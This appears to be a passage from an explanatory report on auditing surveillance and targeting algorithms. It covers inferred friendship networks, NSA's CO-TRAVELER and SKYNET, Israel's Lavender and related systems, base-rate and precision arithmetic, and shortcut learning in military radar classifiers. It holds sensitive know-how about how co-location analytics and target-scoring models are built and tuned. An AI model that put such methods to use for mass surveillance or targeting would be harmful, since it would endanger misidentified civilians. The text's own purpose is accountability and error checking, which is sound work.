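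A predicted tie is weaker evidence than an observed one, because the two people may never have called or met each other. Software should display predicted and observed ties differently. It should also keep predictions out of the next round of training data, where they would look like confirmed facts.

### Friendships inferred from visits in 2026

Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *TraXion*, present a model that infers friendships from people's visit histories without first building a network of known friends. They tested it on visits that users of two location apps, Foursquare and Gowalla, recorded in Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin, and counted a tie as real if the two users were friends on the app. In all three cities, the model beat every rival, including several that learn from a network of known friends. In Tokyo, its ten highest-ranked candidates included the right person 78% of the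 time, compared with 71% for the best rival.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that visits to the same places at overlapping times are enough to recover friendships, but their own further tests make this less certain. One part of their model compares each visit with other people's visits to the same place at about the same time. On the Austin data, a simpler model without this part did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. A version that skipped the general training stage did best in these tests, with an average precision of 0.92 against 0.90 for the full model. The model does find friends, but it may be relying partly on similar habits.

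People with similar habits may not know each other. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews an experiment in which Chen and colleagues predicted the movements of nearly 6,000 Twitter users from those of other people. Friends' movements were generally more useful than strangers', but those of strangers who had visited the same places also helped. In some cases, many strangers predicted a user's movements better than a few friends did.

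The average precision of 0.90 also needs a base rate. The weakest method in the Austin comparison scored about 0.50, roughly what random guessing would score if half of the test pairs were friends, which suggests that the test contained similar numbers of friends and non-friends. Suppose a model finds 80% of real ties and wrongly links 5% of other pairs. On a test with equal numbers of each, 94% of its links are right. Now apply it to a town of 10,000 people with ten real ties each, or 50,000 real ties in all:

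- Correct links: 50,000 × 80% = 40,000
- False links: 49,945,000 × 5% ≈ 2,497,000
- Precision: 40,000 / 2,537,000 ≈ 1.6%

### Communities and central people

Community detection divides a network into groups that have many ties inside them and few between them. One common measure, modularity, takes the share of ties that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share expected if each person had the same number of ties but to random people. Suppose two groups of three mutual friends are joined by one tie. Six of the seven ties fall inside the groups, and half would be expected to by chance, so modularity is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

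A high value is evidence that the groups are distinct, but it does not show what kind of groups they are. A village, a football club and an armed cell can all produce the same pattern. The software can also find groups in a random network, so testers should run it on a copy of the network with its ties shuffled to see how high a value can arise by chance.

Centrality measures rank people by their position in the network. Degree is the number of ties a person has. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Analysts may take a high value as a sign that the person is a courier or a go-between.

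In a hypothetical network, a nurse treats all ten members of two families of five. Everyone has a tie to everyone else in their own family, and the families have no other contact. The nurse has a degree of ten, while everyone else has five. She is also on the only shortest route between the two people in each of the 25 cross-family pairs, so her betweenness is 25 and everyone else's is 0. Both measures rank her as the most important person in the network. They describe her position correctly, but they contain no information about command, membership or intent.

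Centrality also depends on whom the agency chose to watch. If analysts collect every call made by one suspect but only a few calls by anyone else, that suspect will appear central. A real leader who avoids phones may appear with only one contact, or not at all.

### CO-TRAVELER

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has used shared movement to search for unknown associates of known targets. CO-TRAVELER, a set of NSA programs that analysed phone locations, became public in December 2013 through documents that Edward Snowden had leaked to The Washington Post. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA's haul* (2013), a reprint of the Post's story, the agency was collecting five billion mobile phone records a day. It collected in bulk to find these associates, though it had no reason to think most of the phones' owners were relevant to national security. Robert Litt, the intelligence community's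 senior lawyer, said no part of that community was intentionally collecting such data in bulk about phones inside the United States.

NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012) describes CHALKFUN, which analysts could already use. It recorded where a phone had connected to the network and searched for other phones at the same network locations within about an hour. Another program, still in development, gave a pair of phones one point each time they appeared in the same area within an hour of each other, and half a point if the gap was up to two hours. The study describes this score as an indication of the probability that the phones were travelling together, but it cannot be read as a probability until someone has checked how often pairs with that score really travelled together.

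Some of the programs included checks for coincidence. One removed pairs whose phones could not have reached the shared places within ten minutes of each other at a reasonable speed. Another ignored phones that had stayed within a radius of 20 to 50 kilometres, which would exclude most of the visitors to a local market. A program for satellite phones accounted for how many places each phone had visited, so that a very active phone would not match everyone.

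That program grew out of work in which analysts tracked handsets moving between known government and military sites, then inferred that other handsets with similar movements belonged to government forces. The inference may often have been right, but a civilian driver who delivered food to the same bases would have made the same journeys.

The study acknowledges several weaknesses. Programs that matched phones by mast could not link two people standing side by side if they used different networks. A program in testing was sensitive to dense areas and to masts that covered a large territory, and its results could be "enormous", so an analyst might look at only the top ten or top 100 candidates. The study also raises the question of whether combining more databases would significantly increase false positives. It repeats a warning against excluding people who seem to be travelling together by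 chance, because the agency might not know of their relationship. That makes sense when searching for leads, but it also means that people would not be cleared just because they had no known relationship.

Little of this work had been tested in a way that could measure its error rate. One program, designed to detect people following American staff, had been run only on made-up data. Operational analysts had not validated the results of another, which detected meetings. Australia's signals agency tried its version on 16 billion location records and found more candidates by following whole routes than by comparing meeting places, but that does not necessarily make following routes more accurate. The study proposed that an independent organisation compare all the programs on data with known answers. No results from such a comparison, and no false-positive rate for any of the programs, appear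 to be public.

DW's *NSA tracking mobile phones* quotes an internal briefing from May 2012 that described the data collection as "outpacing our ability to ingest, process and store" it.

### False links and how to expose them

Some people acquire ties to members of an armed group because of their work, their family or their phone. The table gives typical cases.

| Person | Why the link appears | What helps to expose it |
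|---|---|---|
| Relative | Shares a home, calls daily and travels with the family | Household records; a chance baseline will not remove the link |
| Shopkeeper | Is present whenever customers come | A chance baseline that keeps the shop's location and hours |
| Medic | Meets and calls people from every group | Known non-members who do the same job |
| User of a shared phone | The software treats several people as one | Removal of that phone from all the data |

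The extreme case is a stallholder who is at the market described earlier for all ten slots every day. The software would record 30 coincidences between the stallholder and each of the 10,000 visitors, more than most friends would reach. Every suspect who shops there would then have a strong tie to the stallholder in the inferred network.

A chance baseline estimates how many links the system would report if nobody had arranged to meet. Testers can keep each person's usual places and hours but shuffle the dates, for example by swapping one Tuesday's record with another's, and then run the same software on the shuffled data. If the real data produce 30,000 links and the shuffled data produce 24,000 on average, routine alone could account for about four-fifths of the 30,000. Unlike the random market, the shuffled data include busy hours. But shuffling cannot identify which links are false, and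 meetings on a fixed timetable may look like coincidence.

Testers can estimate how many uninvolved people the system would connect to someone on a list by including known non-members in the test. Suppose they include the records of 500 people who they have good reason to believe are uninvolved, and the system links 60 of them, or 12%, to a listed person. At that rate, it would link about 2,400 people in a district with 20,000 uninvolved residents. The 500 must resemble the people whom operators will search. A sample of office workers from another city would make the system look much better than one that included nurses, taxi drivers and traders from the district.

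Testers can also remove one data source at a time and see which links remain. Suppose the threshold is ten and a link has a weight of 12, with nine points from shared masts, two from calls and one from a chat group. Without the mast data, the weight falls to three and the link disappears. The link may still be real, since two people can meet without ever calling each other, but the analyst needs to find out how large an area those masts cover and how many other people were there.

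Two sources may also contain the same mistake. If two brothers share a handset that the software attributes to one of them, its call and location records will both include the other brother's activity, and removing one source leaves the error in the other. Testers should therefore also remove one device at a time. The tie between the brothers will probably remain after all these checks because it is real, and whether it is relevant to an attack is a legal question.

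## Checking a score that ranks people as targets

A scoring system combines a person's ties to other people with facts about their movements and devices into one number, and an armed force can rank a whole population by it. The best-known examples are SKYNET, which the NSA built to find couriers in Pakistan, and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Nobody had a complete list of the people these systems were meant to find, so their scores are hard to train and even harder to check.

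### From features to a score

A feature is a fact about a person that software can measure, such as how many SIM cards they used in a month. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) gives examples from a 2021 book by the officer who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, when the Gaza war began. The examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The table adds invented figures for a population of 1,000,000 that includes 2,000 fighters.

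| Feature | Fighters who have it | Others who have it | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat group with a known militant | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| New phone every few months | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Frequent changes of address | 60% | 20% | 3 |

A simple model starts from the odds that a randomly chosen person is a fighter and multiplies them by the ratio for each feature that the person has:

odds = (2,000 / 998,000) × 20 × 5 × 3 ≈ 0.60

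probability = 0.60 / 1.60 ≈ 38%

So a person with all three features is still probably not a fighter. The multiplication also assumes that the features are independent within each group. If people tend to replace their phones when they move house, the model counts one event twice.

War can change these ratios. Suppose that after months of bombing, 90% of fighters and 60% of everyone else have changed phones, and nearly everybody has moved. The ratio for phones falls to 1.5 and the ratio for addresses to 1, so the true probability for the same person is about 6%. A model with weights fixed before the war would still output 38%.

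Real systems use many more features and learn more complicated rules. The book describes "hundreds and thousands" of features, which people choose at first and the machine later finds automatically. Like a face-match score, the rating need not be a probability, even when it runs from 1 to 100. If only 30 in 100 people rated about 80 are members, commanders should not read that rating as an 80% chance of membership.

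### A few known members and everyone else unlabelled

A classifier usually learns from examples of both classes. An intelligence agency may have a list of known members of a group, but it seldom has a list of confirmed non-members. Everyone else is unlabelled, and some of them belong to the group. Researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning.

According to an April 2024 Guardian report, Colonel Yoav, who led Unit 8200's AI centre, described this approach in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him on a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

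The simplest method treats every unlabelled person as a non-member and trains the model to separate listed people from the rest. Its score then estimates the chance that someone is on the list, which is lower than the chance that they are a member. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, two computer scientists, showed in 2008 how to convert one into the other. If the listed members are a random sample of all members, and *c* is the share of members on the list, then:

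score = *c* × probability of membership

Suppose the list contains 200 of the 2,000 fighters, so *c* is 10%. A person with a score of 0.06 then has a 60% chance of being a fighter. If the features separate fighters cleanly from everyone else, developers can estimate *c* by averaging the scores of known fighters held out of training.

Intelligence lists, however, are more likely to include senior people, people who used phones the agency was monitoring and people who lived near its informants. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer called B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. A model trained on the people Israel did know could learn to recognise commanders, or merely people under surveillance, and do badly on the junior operatives it was supposed to find.

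Another common method first finds "reliable negatives", the unlabelled people who least resemble the known members, then trains the model to tell the two groups apart. This reduces the risk of treating hidden members as civilians. But it also leaves out the civilians who most resemble members, such as medics, police officers and members' relatives, so the model is not trained on the people it is most likely to flag wrongly.

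Mistakes on the list of members can distort both the score and the test of it. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The source did not regard the ministry's employees as militants, and said the choice of training data made the system more likely to select civilians. A test that used the same labels would not reveal the problem, because a civil defence worker with a high score would count as a success.

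### Searching a million people

Suppose a model flags 90% of the 2,000 fighters and 1% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800
- Wrong flags: 998,000 × 1% = 9,980
- Precision: 1,800 / 11,780 ≈ 15%

For 90% of the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 200 people, a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. That is one-fiftieth of the original rate, and the model would have to achieve it without missing any more fighters. Confirming such a low rate requires a large sample. If a model flagged none of 15,000 randomly chosen non-members, testers could be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.02%.

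Those 15,000 would have to be people confirmed not to be fighters. With unlabelled people, the test becomes ambiguous. Suppose the agency knows 200 of the fighters, and a better model flags 90% of all fighters but only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 180 known fighters, 1,620 unknown ones and 998 other people, so its precision is 64%. But the agency sees only 180 names it recognises and 2,618 it doesn't. It would calculate a precision of 6% if it counted all the unfamiliar names as errors, and 100% if it counted them all as newly discovered fighters. The model's output can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

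### SKYNET

In May 2015, The Intercept published the NSA's SKYNET slides, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers, who carry messages for leaders who avoid phones. The NSA's analysts used the call and location records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. They computed about 80 features, including overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and whether a phone only received calls.

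The method was a random forest, not deep learning. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which classifies a phone using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made more than three overnight trips in a month. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and chooses each question from only some of the features. If 400 of 500 trees classify a phone as a courier's, its score is 0.8. The score measures agreement among the trees, not the probability that the phone belongs to a courier.

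The analysts had only seven known couriers to work with. They trained the model on six and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from about 100,000 phones chosen at random, which they treated as belonging to ordinary people. At a threshold where the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. After the analysts added training examples from the agency's intelligence reports, the share of phones wrongly flagged fell to 0.008%.

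Applied to 55 million phones, the first rate would produce about 99,000 false flags and the second about 4,400. The slides don't establish how many couriers there were. If there were 200, the better model would find 100 of them, and about 2% of its flags would be correct. The 0.008% rate is also uncertain, since it represents only eight of 100,000 phones. The miss rate is even less certain. If a model found four of seven couriers in a test, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

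In February 2016, Ars Technica published a critique that drew on comments from Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball objected that there were very few known couriers, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records it used for training. Leaving out the seventh courier partly answers him, but if all seven worked for the same network, the seventh probably resembled the other six more than an unknown courier would. The article also argued that choosing phones at random breaks up ordinary people's social networks, while the known couriers remain connected to one another and so stand out. This objection holds only if the analysts computed the social features after drawing the sample, and the slides don't show whether they did.

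One of the highest-scoring phones apparently belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who travels to meet militants and talks to their contacts will have movements and calls much like a courier's.

The Ars Technica headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides described a way to find leads, not orders to strike, and that an agency looking for bin Laden's couriers would want to follow them rather than kill them. His reading fits the slides better, and no public document ties a strike to a SKYNET score. SKYNET scores could still have contributed to strikes, because the United States did use phone metadata in them, as Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, acknowledged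 in 2014. A precision of 2% may be acceptable for leads if analysts investigate each one properly, but it would be indefensible as grounds for an attack.

### Lavender and the systems around it

Abraham's investigation, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, remains the fullest public account of Lavender. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets.

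The sources described two related systems. Habsora, or "the Gospel", marks buildings and other structures. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already marked and alerts an officer when they enter their family homes. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. It also denies using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF (2024) later published a longer account, last updated in October 2026. Under the procedures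 it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. No tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

These denials leave questions open, because a database can store a score for each person, and a list of suspects can guide attacks without being a list of confirmed operatives. The denial of prediction is also hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk. According to Abraham, Yoav's slides showed a machine that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to those operatives. Yoav said his unit would "rank the results and determine the threshold", although he stressed that people made the final decisions. The system he described may not have been Lavender. The longer account still denies that the tools select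 targets on their own, but it does not repeat the denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a terrorist.

Later reporting supports parts of both versions. Ynetnews, summarising a New York Times investigation of December 2024, describes Lavender as a database of suspected terrorists' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description. It also reports that Israel used up its pre-war list of targets within days and then relied heavily on an "unproven" AI-based method to find more. A Washington Post investigation from the same month, republished by the NZ Herald, says Habsora could quickly generate hundreds more targets. These reports strongly support what Abraham's sources said about the pressure for targets, but the accounts of Habsora give little evidence of how accurately Lavender scored people.

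Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the military emphasized speed over accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

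### The 37,000 people

Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. The figure includes everyone marked, whether or not they were approved for attack or killed. The military denied that a kill list exists, and no copy has become public.

A separate leak gives some idea of how many members there were to find. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025, describes a military intelligence database that names 47,653 people whom Israel considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the reporters could not verify. Among 2.3 million residents, that is a base rate of about 2%, ten times the rate in the example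 above. The figure of 37,000 is plausible by comparison, but the similar size does not show that the two lists contain the same people.

The 83% in the title comes from comparing about 8,900 operatives whom the database recorded as dead or probably dead with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. It is not Lavender's error rate either, because most of the other people killed could have been bystanders, people killed in ground fighting or victims of strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender. The military did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but said three weeks later that they were incorrect.

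### The 10% error

According to Abraham, the military approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The check reportedly found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Because the sample contained only selected people, this figure is the system's precision at the threshold then in use and does not measure how many operatives it missed.

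Sampling error is a minor problem here, since a sample of 300 people would give a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. What the staff counted as correct matters more. Abraham says they checked for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere takes the result to mean that 10% of those marked were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as affiliated without being a fighter. If the staff accepted such people as correct, the share of fighters was below 90%.

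The reported figures can be checked against one another. Suppose the 47,653 names were a complete list of fighters, and 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not fighters. It would then have found about 70% of the fighters and wrongly marked about 0.16% of everyone else. If it had wrongly marked 1% of everyone else, there would have been about 22,500 errors, and at most 39% of the 37,000 could have been fighters. The claim of 90% precision therefore implies a very low false-positive rate, which is possible but requires evidence.

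Including people Israel already knew to be operatives may also have raised the measured success rate. If 15,000 of the 37,000 people were on the original list of operatives and all were correctly identified, the 3,700 errors would fall among the 22,000 newly found people, about one in six of whom would be wrongly identified. The published accounts do not show whether the staff excluded known operatives from their sample.

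The 90% figure would be out of date if the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative brought in civil defence workers and police. Suppose 20,000 people were above the original threshold and 90% of them were fighters. If lowering it added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were fighters, precision for the whole group would fall to about 76%. The error rate would then be about 24%, more than twice the 10% that an officer relying on the old figure would expect.

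Other errors may arise after a person is scored. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The rating might then be correct for the operative while the strike hit whoever was carrying his phone. An analyst who checked only whether the file described a Hamas operative would mark the rating correct. The military says that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data, but it has not published an error rate to compare with the sources' 10%.

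### The twenty seconds

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and checked only that the person was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. Permission to bomb then depended on an assessment of expected civilian harm. The military says that an analyst must always examine a target independently. In its reply to +972, preserved in the AI Incident Database, it says that it examines "each target" individually.

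In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Their remark is in a footnote to a study of American cadets and cites the Washington Post investigation, so it adds no new evidence about Lavender. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, reports that an analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. But that passage is about software that finds tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and it does not give the time spent on each recommendation.

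The accounts may describe different things. The military describes its rules, while B. describes what he did with junior suspects during part of the war. A rule that requires an independent examination does not prove that one took place, and one officer's routine does not establish the average for the whole force. The time at which officers opened and approved each file would go a long way towards settling the dispute, if the software recorded it. (Why quick approvals tend to miss errors is a separate question about human judgement.)

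### What a checker needs

Checking the score requires, above all, a sample of people whose membership was established from evidence the model did not use. The database of 47,653 names could help if its captured documents were not used to train Lavender. A checker could then count how many of the people above the threshold on a given day appear in the database. The count would still need careful interpretation, because the documents may be incomplete or old, and someone named in them may have left the group.

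Reports written after strikes are a poor source for checking such a score. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The magazine also cites a Haaretz investigation into 200 people the military said it had killed as "terrorists", of whom only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives. If developers tested a model against such reports, they would count its errors as successes. If they also trained the next version on the reports, it would learn to repeat those errors.

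Checkers should not see the scores. If every file they receive is about someone the system flagged, they will probably expect to find militants. Mixing in files on unflagged people reduces this problem and shows how often the checkers would call an ordinary resident a member.

Checking a random sample of unflagged people is little use for finding missed members. In the million-person example, 200 fighters remain among about 988,000 unflagged people, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about one. A better test is to run the system on known members whom the developers kept out of training and count how many it finds. The test group should include junior members if the system will be used to search for them.

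A log should record each change of threshold, with the time, the old and new values, who made the change and why, and how many people it added. Checkers can then sample the added people separately, because an average over the whole list would hide their higher error rate. The log should also record changes in the definition of a member and names that officers add by hand. Without these records, an investigator could not tell whether someone became a target because of new evidence or because a commander needed more targets that day.

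Precision should also be measured separately for the groups most likely to resemble members. In this invented example, the average is 90%.

| Group | Flagged | Members | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Police and civil defence workers | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Relatives of known members | 1,200 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 7,760 | 97% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

A random sample of 300 flagged people would include only about 24 police and civil defence workers, so the estimate for that group could be off by about 18 percentage points. Checkers should therefore draw a separate sample from each group. They should also look at people who share phones or have recently changed them, people with the same name as a known operative, and minors. One of Abraham's sources said Lavender marked some minors.

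For Lavender, a court or parliamentary committee could first ask for the records of the sample that reportedly led to its approval. These should show how many people were checked, what counted as a correct result, what evidence was used and what threshold was in force. With the threshold log and the list of people approved for attack, an independent team could recalculate the 90% accuracy figure and check whether it still held when the strikes took place.

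## Finding out which features a model relies on

Testers can count a model's errors without knowing why it flagged a person or vehicle, but that count applies only under conditions like those of the test. If a model recognises tanks partly by the grass around them, it may become much less accurate when the tanks move into a town, and testers could not predict this from its error count on grassland. They therefore also need to find out which features of an image or record the model uses.

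### Features that engineers choose and features that a network learns

Engineers used to build most recognition software by deciding what it should measure. Suppose a simple classifier of radar images gives a vehicle two points for being over six metres long and three for a bright reflection where a turret would be, and reports a tank at four points or more. When it reports a tank, an investigator can see that the vehicle had both features and that the classifier would not have reported a tank without the bright reflection. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) notes that systems built from experts' knowledge were often explainable by their nature.

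A deep network takes raw pixels as input and learns during training which features to measure. Early layers usually respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into patterns that may have no name. A-ConvNet, a small network for radar images, has about 300,000 weights, and the widely used ResNet50 has about 23.5 million. An investigator who inspected every weight would not find one that represents a turret, because the network spreads anything like a turret across many weights.

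A model can be hard to understand even when people chose its features, because a model such as SKYNET's random forest can combine them in too many ways to follow. *AI Enabling Technologies* distinguishes an interpretable model, whose workings a person can understand, from an explanation, which describes the output in human terms but may not fully show how the model produced it.

### Radar classifiers that used the background

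A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, even if it is not part of the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) repeats a classic example, in which a network learns to associate snow with wolves because most of its training pictures of wolves show snow.

The best-documented military case concerns MSTAR, a set of radar images that two US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. The images show ten types of vehicle, including T-72 tanks and a bulldozer. Each vehicle is in the centre of its image, surrounded by clutter (radar reflections from the ground). In the standard test, developers train a network on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99%.

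Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of that score requires the vehicle. The experiment used 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, each 128 pixels square. In one version, Shaya blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time. In another version, the network received only a square around the vehicle. Shaya ran each version three times and repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

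| Images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only a square around the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In new scenes the background became harmful, and blanking it out raised Shaya's accuracy by eight percentage points, to 30.8%. That is still poor, so the distant background can't be the whole problem. The square left visible also contains more than the vehicle. In ATRNet-STAR it is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of a typical square is ground or shadow.

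*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that all the MSTAR images show flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of the vegetation can affect its radar reflections. If each vehicle type stood on a different patch of grass, the patch would help a model identify the vehicle. Shaya notes that the collection details that might show whether this happened are not public. Schumacher and colleagues warned about the background clutter in 2004 and 2005, but MSTAR has remained a standard benchmark.

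Training on more radar data did not remove the shortcut. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the other network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2%, higher than the other network. A buyer who compared only the scores on whole images would not have seen this difference.

### Masking or swapping the background

Shaya's result shows that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not how much a network trained on whole images uses that information, because Shaya trained a new network for each version. A tester can measure this by training on whole images and masking parts of them only during the test. By Shaya's account, Belloni and colleagues did this in 2021. Removing the clutter cut accuracy from 98% to 33%, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27%.

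These drops in accuracy may exaggerate the importance of each region, because the network has never processed half-blank images before. Filling the blank area with ground from another image makes the picture more realistic. When Geng and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, but a visible seam or a mismatch in brightness could account for part of the loss.

Li and colleagues divided the credit for a network's score among image regions using the Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be added. Suppose the score for the right vehicle is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the vehicle, 3 with only the clutter and 10 with both. The vehicle adds 4 when it comes before the clutter and 7 when it comes after, an average of 5.5. The clutter adds 3 or 6, an average of 4.5, so it gets 45% of the credit.

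The researchers did this for vehicle, shadow and clutter in eight networks. Clutter received 27% to 50% of the credit, although the networks' test accuracy was 93% to 98%. The most accurate network also relied most on clutter. The exact shares depend on what replaces a missing region, which in this study was faint random noise.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours the pixels that most affect a model's output. A simple method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect that output. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, does a similar calculation on one of the network's last layers and produces a coarser map. Such maps can show that a model relies on a shortcut. In a 2018 study cited by Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR. They found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

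But a map can look plausible whatever the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Maps from Grad-CAM and the simple method changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation did not. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and some maps still highlighted the handwritten digit. Several maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An officer who sees a neat outline of a tank on such a map learns only that the image contains that outline.

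*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and task. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Testers should therefore run them on the kind of imagery the system will process.

A saliency map that passes the random-weights test may still be useless for spotting individual errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from Hanoi. The networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the test. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced the error rate to 42.1%, while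 keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting findings by map gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping them all.

When a model that reads chest images raises a confident false alarm, it has usually relied on strong evidence inside the chest, just as it does for a correct finding. Similarly, a model that mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher may produce a heat map centred on the tanker. The map shows where the influential pixels are but not what about them mattered.

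### Changing one attribute of a record

Testers can test a person's score by changing one entry in the record and running the model again. In the three-feature example from the previous section, removing the recent change of phone lowers the probability that the person is a fighter from 38% to about 11%. Testers can also change an entry that should not matter, such as the person's home district. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that a model may have learned a shortcut if its output changes with a feature that has no causal connection to the class.

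A feature may matter even if changing it doesn't change the model's score. Suppose a model flags anyone who has recently changed either phone or address. If a person has changed both, altering either entry alone leaves the result the same, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Deleting the person's home district may also have no effect if the phone's location data reveal it.

Some edits create impossible records, such as a person who has never travelled but whose phone appears in a different city each week. An analyst can learn little about real people from the model's output for such a record. In an image, a barely visible change that resembles random noise can alter the model's output. This exposes a weakness in the model but does not explain its decision in terms people can understand.

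### Probing the network's internal numbers

Testers with access to a network's layers often record one layer's output for many images and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the images from that output, such as the type of ground. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about the ground. The network may not use that information, so testers still have to alter it and see whether the network's decision changes.

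Other methods produce images or descriptions of what activates an internal feature. *DEXTER* (2025) used one of these methods and found that none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" in a standard image classifier included a sled. However, people can easily misread such images, and a feature may respond to several unrelated things.

Testers can check a method by planting a shortcut in the data, because they then know what the method should find. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tied the background of MSTAR images to the vehicle type and examined the model's internal measures for each part of the image. The model scored 99.3% on test images with the planted signal and 92.7% on clean ones. Outsiders can rarely do this work, since it usually requires the supplier's model weights as well as its software.

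### Testing in another place or season

Testing a model on data from a new place can expose a shortcut that nobody thought to look for. Testers must keep all data from certain places or months out of training. If they divide the images at random, near-identical pictures of the same parked vehicle may end up in both the training and test sets.

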